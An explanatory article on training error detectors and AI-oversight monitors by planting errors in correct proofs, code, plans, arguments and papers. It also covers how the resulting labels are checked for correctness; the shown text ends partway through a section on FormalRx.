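# Training error detectors for AI oversight by corrupting correct solutions

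## Why correct work is corrupted to make training examples

An error detector is a model that distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The work can be a proof, program, plan or argument, and it increasingly comes from another AI system. Developers use detectors to pick the best of several answers, to reward a model during training, and to monitor AI systems in use. Training a detector requires examples of sound work (positives) and examples labeled as flawed (negatives). Positives are fairly easy to collect, but negatives with reliable labels are not, so some developers make their own by inserting an error into correct work.

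An injected error is one that someone adds on purpose, whether by a fixed rule, by hand or with a language model. A natural error is one that a person or model makes while trying to get the work right. A corruption operator is a procedure that turns correct work into a flawed version. It can be as simple as a rule that swaps a plus for a minus, or it can be a language model with a long list of error types to choose from.

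The idea of planting errors in correct work comes from software engineering. In the early 1970s Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding known bugs in programs to keep programmers alert and to measure how many they caught. He took the idea from an air-defence system that showed its radar operators artificial aircraft. Harlan Mills of IBM used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remained, a method called fault seeding. Suppose an engineer plants 20 bugs, and testers find 15 of them and 30 natural ones. The testers caught three quarters of the planted bugs. If they caught natural bugs at the same rate, the program had 40 of those, and 10 are still in it. The estimate depends on that assumption. Mutation testing, from the same decade, uses small artificial faults to evaluate a program's tests. Machine-learning researchers later used planted errors as training data, first for models that detect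 bugs or altered text, and then for models that check the work of other AI systems.

### What detectors take in and give out

A reward model scores a proposed answer to a problem. Developers use the score to select among answers or to train the model that writes them. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole answer, while a process reward model scores every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model at OpenAI to estimate the probability that each step of a mathematical solution is correct. They scored the whole solution as the product of those probabilities, so a single bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score is about 0.09.

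Lightman and colleagues labelled each solution only up to its first error, meaning the first step that does not follow from what comes before it. The correctness of later steps can be ambiguous. If one step finds that x is 2 when it should be 3, the next may do correct algebra with the wrong number, and annotators can reasonably disagree about whether that later step is right.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some of the literature uses "process reward model" in a different sense, for a model that estimates the chance that a half-finished solution will end in the right answer. A solver can recover from a wrong step, so a step can be wrong even when the chance of success is high.

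A critic gives written feedback instead of a numerical score. OpenAI's critic, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and attaches a comment to each about what is wrong with it. Training a critic therefore takes more than a right-or-wrong label, because somebody has to judge whether each comment describes a real problem.

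A monitor checks what another system writes or does and produces an alarm, or a score that can trigger one. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes automated code review as an "output monitor", to be used alongside monitors that read an AI system's reasoning or follow its actions. The paper's reason for automating review is that coding systems already produce more code than people can check thoroughly. The same detector can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a critic that reviews every change to a codebase is also a monitor.

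### Where negatives come from

The most direct way to get training examples is to have people read a model's work and mark the mistakes. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels this way, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Even at that scale, they did not want to use labels on solutions with obvious mistakes, so they mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current reward model rated highly.

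Harder problems make the labels slower to get and less certain. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers eventually gave them reference solutions. Each solution needed agreement from three annotators, out of at most five, and about 30 percent of the solutions did not reach it. The first three annotators agreed on only 48 percent of the flawed solutions to the hardest set of problems, compared with 96 percent of the sound solutions to grade-school problems.

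For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert labour to label 1,860 steps in 200 olympiad-level solutions by leading models of the time, or about a quarter of an hour per step. Reviewing code is also slow. The contractors McAleese and colleagues hired took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique of one answer.

A much cheaper source is a model that answers the same question many times, combined with an automatic check. The developer keeps the answers whose final number differs from the reference or whose program fails a test. These errors are natural, and if they come from the model that the detector will later help to train or check, they are also on-policy, meaning they are the kind the detector will have to catch. But the check labels the whole answer without locating the error, and it passes flawed reasoning that happens to reach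 the right result. Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps in 3.5 percent of the grade-school solutions with correct final answers, and in 51.8 percent of those from their hardest set. So the check misses flawed reasoning most often on hard problems, where a detector would be most useful, and a proof or a plan may have no final answer to check.

To get labels for single steps without paying people, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, estimated the quality of a step from what happens after it. A language model receives the solution up to step $i$ and finishes it $N$ times, reaching the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. If the correct answer is $a^*$, the step's score is the share of continuations that reach it:

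$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.375. A more lenient variant calls the step good if at least one continuation succeeds. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *SCAN* that labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 model runs.

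The bigger problem is that continuations measure whether a model can reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. A capable model may correct an earlier mistake, so that the flawed step scores well, and a weak model may make a mistake later, so that a correct step scores badly. Ding and colleagues observed both effects. The first places the estimated first error too late, and the second places it too early. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that such labels matched human labels on only 61 to 67 percent of steps. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, as continuations from a general model with 32 billion parameters gave slightly worse labels than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

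*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared process reward models trained on labels from different sources. It tested them on ProcessBench, where the score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. Labels from continuations, on 860,000 solutions, gave an average score of 40.1. When a large language model judged the steps of the same solutions directly, the average rose to 46.5. Human labels gave 56.5 with only 264,000 examples. The human labels came with a different set of solutions, so the labels don't account for all of that last gap, but the results are still good evidence for the ranking.

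The order reversed when the same detectors had to choose the best of eight answers. Those trained on continuation labels scored slightly higher than those trained on human labels (65.9 against 64.9). This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that continuation labels teach a model to predict success, which is useful for choosing answers but much less useful for finding mistakes.

A developer who corrupts correct work chooses the error, so they don't have to search for one. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) argue that a negative example is useful for training a process reward model only if it specifies where the reasoning first went wrong, why that step does not follow, and how the reasoning should continue from the mistake. A corruption operator can determine all three in advance. It can also produce several negative examples from one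 correct solution. *FormalRx* (2026), which covers the translation of mathematics from ordinary to formal language, started with about 17,000 correct translations. A language model turned these into 70,000 flawed candidates, of which 52,521 passed the checks, each labeled with the error's type, location and explanation. The drawbacks are that the developer first needs reliably correct work, and that the resulting errors are deliberate rather than accidental.

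### One changed comparison sign

This Python function counts how many scores are at or above a pass mark:

```python
def count_passing(scores, pass_mark):
    passed = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score >= pass_mark: passed += 1
    return passed
```

With scores of 38, 50 and 72 and a pass mark of 50, the original code returns 2, but changing `>=` on the fourth line to `>` makes it return 1.

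The edit supplies nearly everything a developer would want to record about this example. The label is "flawed", the location is line 4, the explanation is that the function no longer counts a score equal to the pass mark, and the repair is the original line. Nobody had to read the program to learn this. A reviewer who saw only the altered version would have to think of the boundary case, and a test in which no score equals 50 would miss the bug.

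Different detectors use different parts of that record. An outcome reward model needs the label, a process reward model also needs the location, and a critic can learn from the explanation. The repair is useful for training models that correct mistakes. *CECOR* (2026), for example, changes one fact in a true statement and uses the original as the target correction. But the record is of little use if the edit did not introduce an error. If the pass mark were 49.5 and all scores were whole numbers, the two versions would behave identically and the label would be false.

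### The question of natural errors

The method's value depends almost entirely on whether a detector trained on injected errors also finds natural ones. Fault seeding relied on the same assumption fifty years ago. Pandit and colleagues refused to put injected errors in their benchmark because these "may not represent naturally occurring errors" in what models write. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic largely on bugs that contractors had inserted, but concede that such bugs do not come from the natural distribution of model errors.

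Training a detector on injected errors may fail in two ways. First, the errors may be of the wrong kinds. Changing a sign is easy, but producing a misunderstanding of the whole problem is hard, and a detector trained only on changed signs may miss such a misunderstanding. Second, the edit may leave a trace unrelated to correctness, such as a sentence in a slightly different style from its neighbours. The detector can use this trace as a shortcut, scoring almost perfectly on injected errors while learning almost nothing about mistakes.

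Answering the question requires testing the detector on natural errors. The two most important measures are recall, the share of errors it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the most blatant mistake will probably have perfect precision. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes the ideal for proofs as finding every real error without flagging any false ones. In the tests by Pandit and colleagues, the weaker models had low recall because they marked nearly every step as correct.

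Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are flawed where the detector is used. For example, a detector might catch 90 percent of flawed items and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound ones. If a dataset pairs every original with one corrupted copy, half its items are flawed, so on 10,000 items the detector raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, for a precision of about 95 percent. If only 1 item in 100 is flawed, the same detector raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones on 10,000 items, and its precision falls to about 15 percent.

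The base rate can be far lower than that for monitors. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests by staff, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand sound runs would raise 10,000 false alarms for every ten million of them.

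## Ways of putting an error into correct work

The following proof shows that two odd numbers always have an even sum:

1. Let $m$ and $n$ be odd. Then $m = 2a+1$ and $n = 2b+1$ for some whole numbers $a$ and $b$.
2. Their sum is $(2a+1)+(2b+1) = 2a+2b+2$.
3. This equals $2(a+b+1)$.
4. Since $a+b+1$ is a whole number, $m+n$ is even.

The simplest way to corrupt the proof is to add an arithmetic slip, such as writing $2(a+b+2)$ in line 3. Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0 shows the mistake, since line 2 then equals 2 and line 3 equals 4. The conclusion is still true, and line 4 still uses $a+b+1$, which no longer appears in line 3.

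A subtler error is to use the same letter for both numbers. Line 1 then sets $m = 2a+1$ and $n = 2a+1$, and the sum becomes $4a+2 = 2(2a+1)$, which is even. The algebra and the conclusion are correct, but the proof only covers the case where $m$ and $n$ are equal. Someone who checked only the equations, or only the conclusion, would accept it.

An early error can also carry forward. If line 2 wrongly gives the sum as $2a+2b+1$, then line 3 becomes $2(a+b)+1$, and the conclusion in line 4 is that the sum is odd. That conclusion is false, but the only mistake is in line 2, because the later lines follow correctly from it.

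### Six families of operator

| Operator | Input besides the correct work | Output | Cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A list of allowed changes | The work with a symbol or name changed | Almost nothing | The change is harmless or obvious |
| Near-neighbor substitution | A search index or a table of similar parts | Work that uses a genuine but unsuitable part | One lookup per edit | The substitute works too |
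| Deletion and refill | A language model | Work with the model's own attempt in the gap | One model call per attempt | The model fills the gap correctly |
| Error from a list | A language model and a named error type | Work with an error of that type, often explained | One or more model calls, plus checking | The model makes a different error, or none |
| Rewriting one step | A new version of that step | Work with one false step | One edit | The next step still continues from the original |
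| Changing a step and recomputing | A way to redo the later steps | Work that is consistent after the first error | Grows with the number of later steps | The conclusion comes out true anyway |

Rewriting and recomputing deal with the rest of the work, so a developer can combine either with any of the other four methods.

A program applies a fixed rule by finding the places where it fits, picking one and making the change. A wrong-operator rule might turn $a+b+1$ in line 3 into $a-b+1$, which makes the equation false. A rule that swaps two arguments would turn $m+n$ into $n+m$, which has the same value, so the label "flawed" would be wrong. The result also depends on the rule's scope. Replacing $b$ with $a$ only in line 1 leaves a proof that uses $b$ without defining it, while replacing it everywhere gives the same-letter proof, though with the telltale phrase "whole numbers $a$ and $a$"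 in line 1.

Rules work well in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) corrupted short Lean proofs in seven ways. One cites the rule $ab = ba$ where the proof needs $a+b = b+a$, another refers to a nonexistent assumption, and a third deletes the last line. Lean supplied all the labels.

Near-neighbor substitution replaces part of the work with something similar. Line 4 relies on the fact that the sum of whole numbers is a whole number. An operator could substitute the corresponding fact about products, which is true and familiar but irrelevant here. To catch this error, a detector has to check whether the fact fits the step, not just whether it is true.

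Deleting a step can produce an error even if nothing replaces it. In *LeanTutor*, Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) imitated students who skip necessary steps by removing one of the last three lines from correct proofs, which produced 146 incorrect ones. They acknowledge that this misses other kinds of student error and sometimes looks unrealistic. Whether a shortened proof counts as incorrect also depends on how much detail a reader expects. For example, without line 3, the odd-numbers proof goes straight from $2a+2b+2$ to "even", and most readers would accept that.

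In a refill, the developer has a language model restore the missing part and keeps only the failed attempts. A capable model would correctly restore almost any line of the odd-numbers proof, so refills yield errors only where the work is hard for the model. The advantage is that these errors are close to natural ones, because they come from attempts at a correct proof.

A list of error types gives the developer more control. If the type is "proves only a special case", a model might write the same-letter proof, or one that assumes $m$ and $n$ are consecutive odd numbers. A rule that changes a single symbol would not produce the second proof. But the model doesn't always make the type of error it was asked for.

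Rewriting a single step often leaves it inconsistent with the next one. After the arithmetic slip in line 3, line 4 still refers to $a+b+1$, so a detector could find the error by comparing neighboring lines without doing any algebra. One remedy is to cut the solution off after the changed step, which is enough for a process reward model that needs labels only up to the first error.

The other remedy is to recompute the later steps, with a symbolic program for algebra or a language model for prose. This removes the mismatch between the error and the steps after it, but the conclusion may still be correct. If the corrupted line 2 gives the sum as $2a+2b+4$, line 3 becomes $2(a+b+2)$ and the proof still concludes, correctly, that the sum is even. A developer who labels solutions by their conclusions would label this one as sound.

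### APRIL's broken Lean proofs

In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) used several of these operators to build the APRIL dataset, released that February. They started with 56,090 proofs from public collections and kept the 39,492 that compiled in one fixed version of Lean. Some were machine-written proofs of two or three lines, while those annotated by human experts averaged 51 lines. They then used four operators to produce 260,125 proofs that fail to compile.

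Theorem substitution replaces one theorem that a proof cites with a related one. It retrieves up to five candidates with a search engine, discards trivial variants and inserts one of the rest. The replacement usually differs slightly in its conditions or conclusion, and the compiler may not report a problem until many lines later. Tactic substitution replaces one to three tactics, the commands that tell Lean how to carry out a step, with others from the same group. For example, it may replace a solver for nonlinear inequalities with one for linear inequalities.

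The two refill operators blank out either a single line or everything after a randomly chosen line, up to half the proof, and prompt the language model DeepSeek-V3 for a correct completion. Wang and colleagues kept only the corrupted proofs that the compiler rejected. Each entry also includes the compiler's message, the original proof as the repair, and an explanation by DeepSeek-V3. For a substituted theorem, the explanation prompt named both the right and the wrong theorem, so DeepSeek-V3 didn't have to identify the error itself.

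Wang and colleagues also describe the strategies they discarded. Asking a model for an "interesting" error produced the same few superficial changes, even when they raised the randomness of its output. When they gave it a list of well-known Lean pitfalls, the model often ignored them, rewrote five to ten lines or altered the theorem itself, and many of the results still compiled.

Translation did not work either. Translating single lines into English and back produced unrealistic errors. Whole proofs translated through English, or through another proof language called Rocq, came back too different to count as flawed versions of the originals. A round trip through Lean 3, an older version of Lean, often left the proof correct. Blanking out lines in the middle of a proof failed because models ignored the code after the gap.

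Finally, they collected failed attempts by one proving model and asked another to repair them, but the second model usually wrote a new proof from scratch. That strategy would have given them natural errors, but not a matching correct proof for each.

Two of the four surviving operators make mechanical swaps, and the other two prompt a model for a correct completion, so none of them prompts a model to make a mistake. Prompting for mistakes probably doesn't always fail, since about three quarters of the candidates that a model wrote for FormalRx from a list of error types passed its checks. Making a mistake on request may be harder in Lean, where a small edit can easily break several things at once.

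Wang and colleagues then trained models to repair the broken proofs in one attempt, using the compiler's message. Training raised the share of proofs repaired by Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, from 1.1 percent to 27.4 percent. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialist prover eight times as large, repaired 26.8 percent without this training. Qwen3-4B reached 31.2 percent when they trained it only to repair proofs and not to explain the errors as well.

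The 1,835 test errors came from the same four operators as the training data. The test theorems were new, so the models couldn't simply recall the repaired proofs, but they may have learned to undo these particular edits. The results for each operator point in that direction:

| Operator | Broken proofs | Share | Repairs by Qwen3-4B, before and after training | Repairs by Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, before and after training |
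|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem substitution | 154,870 | 59.5% | 0.5% → 26.8% | 12.7% → 36.8% |
| Tactic substitution | 62,150 | 23.9% | 1.8% → 39.7% | 19.6% → 41.7% |
| Refill of several lines | 24,786 | 9.5% | 0.0% → 13.2% | 19.4% → 20.8% |
| Refill of one line | 18,319 | 7.0% | 2.5% → 16.0% | 20.0% → 18.5% |
| All | 260,125 | 100% | 1.1% → 27.4% | 15.5% → 34.6% |

The 8-billion-parameter Goedel model, which could already write Lean proofs, improved a great deal on swapped theorems and tactics. It barely changed on the refills, where the errors came from a model's attempts to write correct Lean. Qwen3-4B improved on all the error types, but it started near zero and probably had to learn to write valid Lean first. Goedel's result on refills isn't conclusive, because the test set has only 344 refill errors and the training set has relatively few. Still, refill errors resemble natural errors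 more than any others in APRIL do.

### Plans

Each step in a plan, as in a proof, relies on what earlier steps achieved. In classical planning, every action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that it brings about. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) corrupted valid plans so that some never reach the goal and others contain an action whose precondition doesn't hold. Some of the corrupted plans differ from a valid plan by a single action.

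In one example, a robot with one gripper must swap two balls between two rooms. It needs a charged battery to pick up a ball, dropping a ball drains the battery, and moving recharges it. So after dropping the first ball, the robot drives to the other room and back to recharge before it picks up the second.

Deleting that detour leaves the robot without the charge it needs, even though the deletion looks like an improvement. Moving the detour after the pick-up has the same effect. If the robot picks up the second ball while still holding the first, it breaks the one-gripper constraint. Removing the final drop leaves a plan in which every action works but the robot never puts down the second ball. A simulator can detect all of these errors by running the plan.

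Plans for AI agents are harder to check, because their steps are described in ordinary language, each paired with a software tool. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on corrupted plans. They corrupted a plan by replacing a tool with a similar one, dropping steps from the middle, or compressing several steps into one. They accepted a change only if each tool's output was still a type of data that the next tool could take, so that the corrupted plan looked executable.

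The labels come from the log of edits. The detector learns which steps and which links between steps an edit affected, and it also learns a score for the whole plan:

$$y = e^{-c/\tau}$$

Here $c$ is the sum of the penalties for all edits, with larger penalties for more serious ones, and $\tau$ is a constant. An untouched plan scores 1. These labels take very little effort to produce, but the log records only that something changed. If the similar tool does the job just as well, or the dropped step was unnecessary, the label is wrong.

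The detector was still useful on plans that nobody had corrupted. Hao and colleagues used its scores to guide corrections to plans written by language models, and improved on the best earlier method by a relative 2 percent for individual steps, 9 percent for links and 16 percent for whole plans.

An earlier example, *PlaSma* (2023), describes a detector meant to check that the steps of everyday plans are complete and in a sensible order. The detector was trained on 3,000 human-written plans and automatically generated invalid steps. It reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 78 percent on held-out examples.

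### Arguments and citations

No compiler or simulator can test an argument in ordinary language, so developers usually use a language model and a list of fallacies to insert errors. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) made 297 fallacious arguments this way. For each one, they picked a fallacy at random from a list of 25 and asked GPT-5.2 to insert it into an existing argument.

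The model first received a reconstruction of the argument, with its stated and unstated premises and its conclusion written out separately. This helped it place the fallacy in the core logic instead of in a side remark. The list of fallacies includes both "denying the antecedent" and "fallacy of the inverse", which are two names for the same mistake, so a detector that had to name the fallacy would sometimes be marked wrong for a correct answer.

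One item on the list is the quantifier shift, which turns "everyone has a mother" into "someone is everyone's mother". The same-letter proof makes this mistake. Every odd number equals $2k+1$ for some $k$, but the proof uses one $k$ as if it worked for all of them.

Other fallacy datasets don't start from a sound argument. For *CoCoLoFa* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024), 143 crowd workers used a language model to help them write comments on news articles, and many of the comments contain a fallacy of a specified type. *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024) describes prompts that give ChatGPT only a topic and a type of fallacy. Both methods produce labeled negatives, but because these have no matching sound arguments, they may differ from sound arguments in tone, length or opinion as well as in logic.

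A citation can be wrong because the cited work doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Software can check for the first kind of error automatically. *CiteAudit* (2026) altered the titles, authors or other details of real references, and kept an altered version only if no scholarly record matched it. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) also checks the operator that makes the edits, using a program that reruns each edit on the original reference and confirms that it changed only the intended fields.

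Unsupported claims are harder to verify, though not necessarily harder to make. *ScientistCrew* (2026) swaps the reference attached to a sentence for another from the same paper, or widens a claim from one dataset to both. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead had researchers distort correct citations by hand, for example by turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media, and write an explanation for each.

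Their dataset has 1,453 citations, of which 504 are correct, and nine categories of error. They found natural examples of every category except the catch-all "other" in published papers, so the categories are realistic, though not necessarily equally common. When two annotators relabeled some of each other's distortions without seeing the intended category, their agreement was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who plants an error therefore can't be sure that others will classify it the same way.

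### Flaws planted in scientific papers

The easiest way to corrupt a paper is to make it contradict itself. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes find-and-replace edits that change a number in the abstract but not in the results, reverse a conclusion, or misdescribe a figure. The correct version is usually still somewhere in the paper, so these errors are easy to confirm, but a detector can also often find them by comparing passages, without following the reasoning.

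Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, corrupt the reasoning itself. A language model first extracts the paper's results, the conclusions drawn from them and the overall finding. It then makes one of three changes:

- It overstates the finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition.
- It adds a result to a conclusion that the experiments never produced.
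- It weakens or negates a result, so that the conclusion no longer follows.

The model then revises the related passages of the paper to match the change, much as later steps are recomputed after an error is inserted in a solution. Extracting the reasoning takes about five minutes, and each flawed version then takes about two. Annotators judged that 90 percent of the edits made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed about this, so the figure is rough.

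Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless edits to the same papers, such as changing American spelling to British. If an automatic reviewer reacts equally to these edits and to the flaws, it is reacting to the editing and not to the flaws. None of the reviewers they tested, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reacted significantly more to the flaws.

A fixed list of errors may have little to do with what a particular paper argues. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore had a model list each paper's main claims and write an error that would undermine each one. From 623 machine-learning papers, GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025. The researchers discarded errors that the model judged too easy or could find in a fresh reading of the altered paper. After some further losses for technical reasons, 468 errors remained from GPT-5 and 1,287 from Gemini.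 The researchers used one per paper from each model, for 713 in total. In a sample of 59 from each model, people judged 97 percent of GPT-5's errors and 90 percent of Gemini's to be real. The others mostly restated an assumption or limitation the paper already had.

When a developer cannot prove that a change is an error, they can make a weaker claim about it. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) labels a corrupted experiment only as less sound than the original. Each experiment comes from a published paper and is rewritten as a proposal of about a thousand words. A model plans a flaw from a list of facts about the experiment before editing the text, which helps ensure that the edit changes the method rather than the style. The median edit changes 2 percent of the words.

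Other models check that the edit departs from the paper, changes the experiment someone would run, and can be detected without the source. They also check for wording that gives the edit away. The resulting 1,858 pairs cover eight types of flaw. The most common is a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the thing under test.

Ebadian and colleagues estimate from a human review of 210 pairs that 86 percent of the dataset is valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the method had changed but thought the new version might be a reasonable alternative. Substituting a theorem can fail in the same way, when the substitute also works, but a compiler can detect that case.

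Selecting for difficulty makes the problem worse, since some of the hardest examples are hard because they contain no clear error. Among reviewed pairs, 93 percent were valid when at least two of the three strongest models had judged them correctly, compared with 66 percent when all three had been wrong.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that deleting text is another way to make errors hard to detect. He worked with the model Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 types, but the first version was far too easy for current models. Deletions made better errors, such as removing the sentence that explained how the authors calculated their main measure. Eleven AI systems and configurations together caught 93 of the final 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the authors had reported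 all their measures and exclusions. Every remaining sentence in that paper could be true, so detecting the error would require knowing what a psychology paper should report.

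## Checking that the corrupted version is wrong

Some edits leave correct work correct whatever the input. This Python function returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

Replacing `>` with `>=` changes the result of the comparison only when the numbers are equal, and then both versions return the same value. Software testers call an altered program a mutant, or an equivalent mutant if it behaves exactly like the original. A corruption operator that made this edit would record "flawed, line 2", and training would then penalize a detector for correctly finding nothing wrong.

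*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4 to 39 percent of mutants behave identically to the original program. No algorithm can identify all of these equivalent mutants, because program equivalence is undecidable in general.

Language models also produce "bugs" that don't change what the code does. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a tool that has a model write privacy faults into code from WhatsApp, Instagram and other products. Of 31,677 altered versions, or mutants, 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests, and a quarter of those were identical to the original code. The researchers also checked 381 mutants that tests hadn't caught and found that 36 percent behaved the same as the original. In 93 of these, the model had only added a comment, such as one beginning "Introduce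 a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated". The rate among all mutants is probably lower, since tests can only catch mutants that behave differently from the original.

The original can be wrong too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean. Seven were false as published because an assumption, usually a trivial one, was missing. One of them bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of $\log \ell$, which is impossible when $\ell = 1$ because the logarithm is then 0. The theorem needs the assumption $\ell \geq 2$. If a developer used the published version as a positive example, and an operator added $\ell \geq 2$ as a "redundant premise", the false theorem would be labelled "sound" and the repaired one "flawed".

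Some popular datasets are much worse. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics in Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that about 40 percent of the formal statements in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, are faulty. A flawed original also makes the label for the error's location wrong. If step 2 is already wrong and the operator changes step 5, the label marks step 5 as the first error instead of step 2.

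Wrong labels distort testing as well as training. If one in ten solutions labeled flawed is actually correct, a perfect detector will appear to have 90 percent recall, and a detector can score higher only by flagging correct solutions.

### What each check misses

A proof checker is the most certain test. When Lean rejects a proof, the formal text is certainly invalid, and APRIL's labels come from this check. But the cause may be a misnamed theorem rather than a mathematical mistake. Acceptance has limits too, because Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automated checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 were mechanically certified, including theorems with counterexamples and theorems that hold only because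 their assumptions contradict each other.

An ordinary compiler checks much less, since most buggy programs compile. It can still reveal some equivalent mutants, because an original and a mutant that compile to the same machine code behave the same. But many equivalent pairs compile to different code. In tests by Shu and colleagues, the best compiler method had an F1 score of 51 percent on Java and 10 percent on C, while the best classifiers built on pretrained language models scored 82 and 75 percent. The compiler scores somewhat understate how well the method works, because the researchers counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer.

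A test suite can confirm that a change broke a solution if the original passes a test that the corrupted version fails. If the corrupted version passes every test, it may behave the same as the original, or the tests may not cover the case where the two differ. A developer who keeps only the corrupted versions that fail gets reliable labels but loses the bugs that are hardest to notice.

For algebra and logic, a solver can test whether a changed step follows from the steps before it. Let $P_1, \dots, P_k$ be everything established so far, including the conditions of the problem, and let $s'$ be the changed step. The solver looks for a case that satisfies

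$$P_1 \wedge \dots \wedge P_k \wedge \neg s'$$

A solver can search for a case where the problem's conditions and the earlier steps hold but the changed step is false. Any such case proves that the step doesn't follow. Suppose the previous step is $x^2 = 9$ and the operator shortens "$x = 3$ or $x = -3$" to "$x = 3$". The solver finds $x = -3$, so the label "flawed" is right. If the problem restricts $x$ to positive values, no such case exists and the edit is harmless. Developers of process reward models use a version of this check on the steps before the change. The check misses steps that are true but unjustified, so a solution that goes directly from the question to the correct answer passes. It also depends on an accurate translation into symbols, which is hard to get for most prose.

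A second model can judge almost any kind of work, but its errors are harder to predict. The judge in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* found only 47 percent of equivalent mutants. Adding a simple program that strips out new comments and discards identical code raised the share found to 96 percent, with 95 percent precision. The researchers attribute that result mainly to the mutants, most of which were obviously harmful or obviously harmless.

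A stricter check by a judge can reject many more good problems. *VeRA* (2026) describes a test in which a judge sees five proposed answers to a mathematics problem, two from a trusted program and three altered. On 50 competition problems, accepting a problem when the judge classified at least four answers correctly let through one bad problem and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five to be classified correctly removed the bad problem but rejected 14 good ones.

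Human experts also miss errors. For the ConsistencyCheck benchmark in *ReForm* (2025), three annotators compared each formal statement, drawn from miniF2F or ProofNet, with its original wording. *Fyan* (2026) reports a second check of 150 statements that the annotators had passed. Eight were not equivalent to the original, and 12 relied on something that the original doesn't state. Another 36 were equivalent, but only by an argument that the reader has to supply, and whether those count as errors depends on what the developer needs. A model judge instructed to accept only the same statement still accepted 48 of the 56 statements in these three groups.

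One of the eight concerned two permutations that never move the same element. The Lean version required every element to be moved by exactly one of them, which contradicts another assumption, so the theorem was vacuously true.

Expert review can also miss errors that AI models catch. Browning and colleagues had mathematicians with Lean experience review all 50 of their formal statements. Audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the statements, and the researchers confirmed and fixed these mistakes before release. The models could test special cases in Lean as they read, which probably helped.

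### FormalRx's two filters

*FormalRx*, from July 2026, combines several of these checks. Of its 17,825 correct translations, 10,346 came from Mathlib, Lean's main library. It left out miniF2F and ProofNet because of their known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 worked through a list of 28 error types and wrote a corrupted version for each type that applied, producing 70,832 candidates.

Lean compiled 56,673 of the altered theorems, or 80 percent. Many of the failures came from outdated syntax rather than the injected error. The theorems have no proofs attached, so compiling shows only that they are well formed, and an altered theorem that is still correct can also compile.

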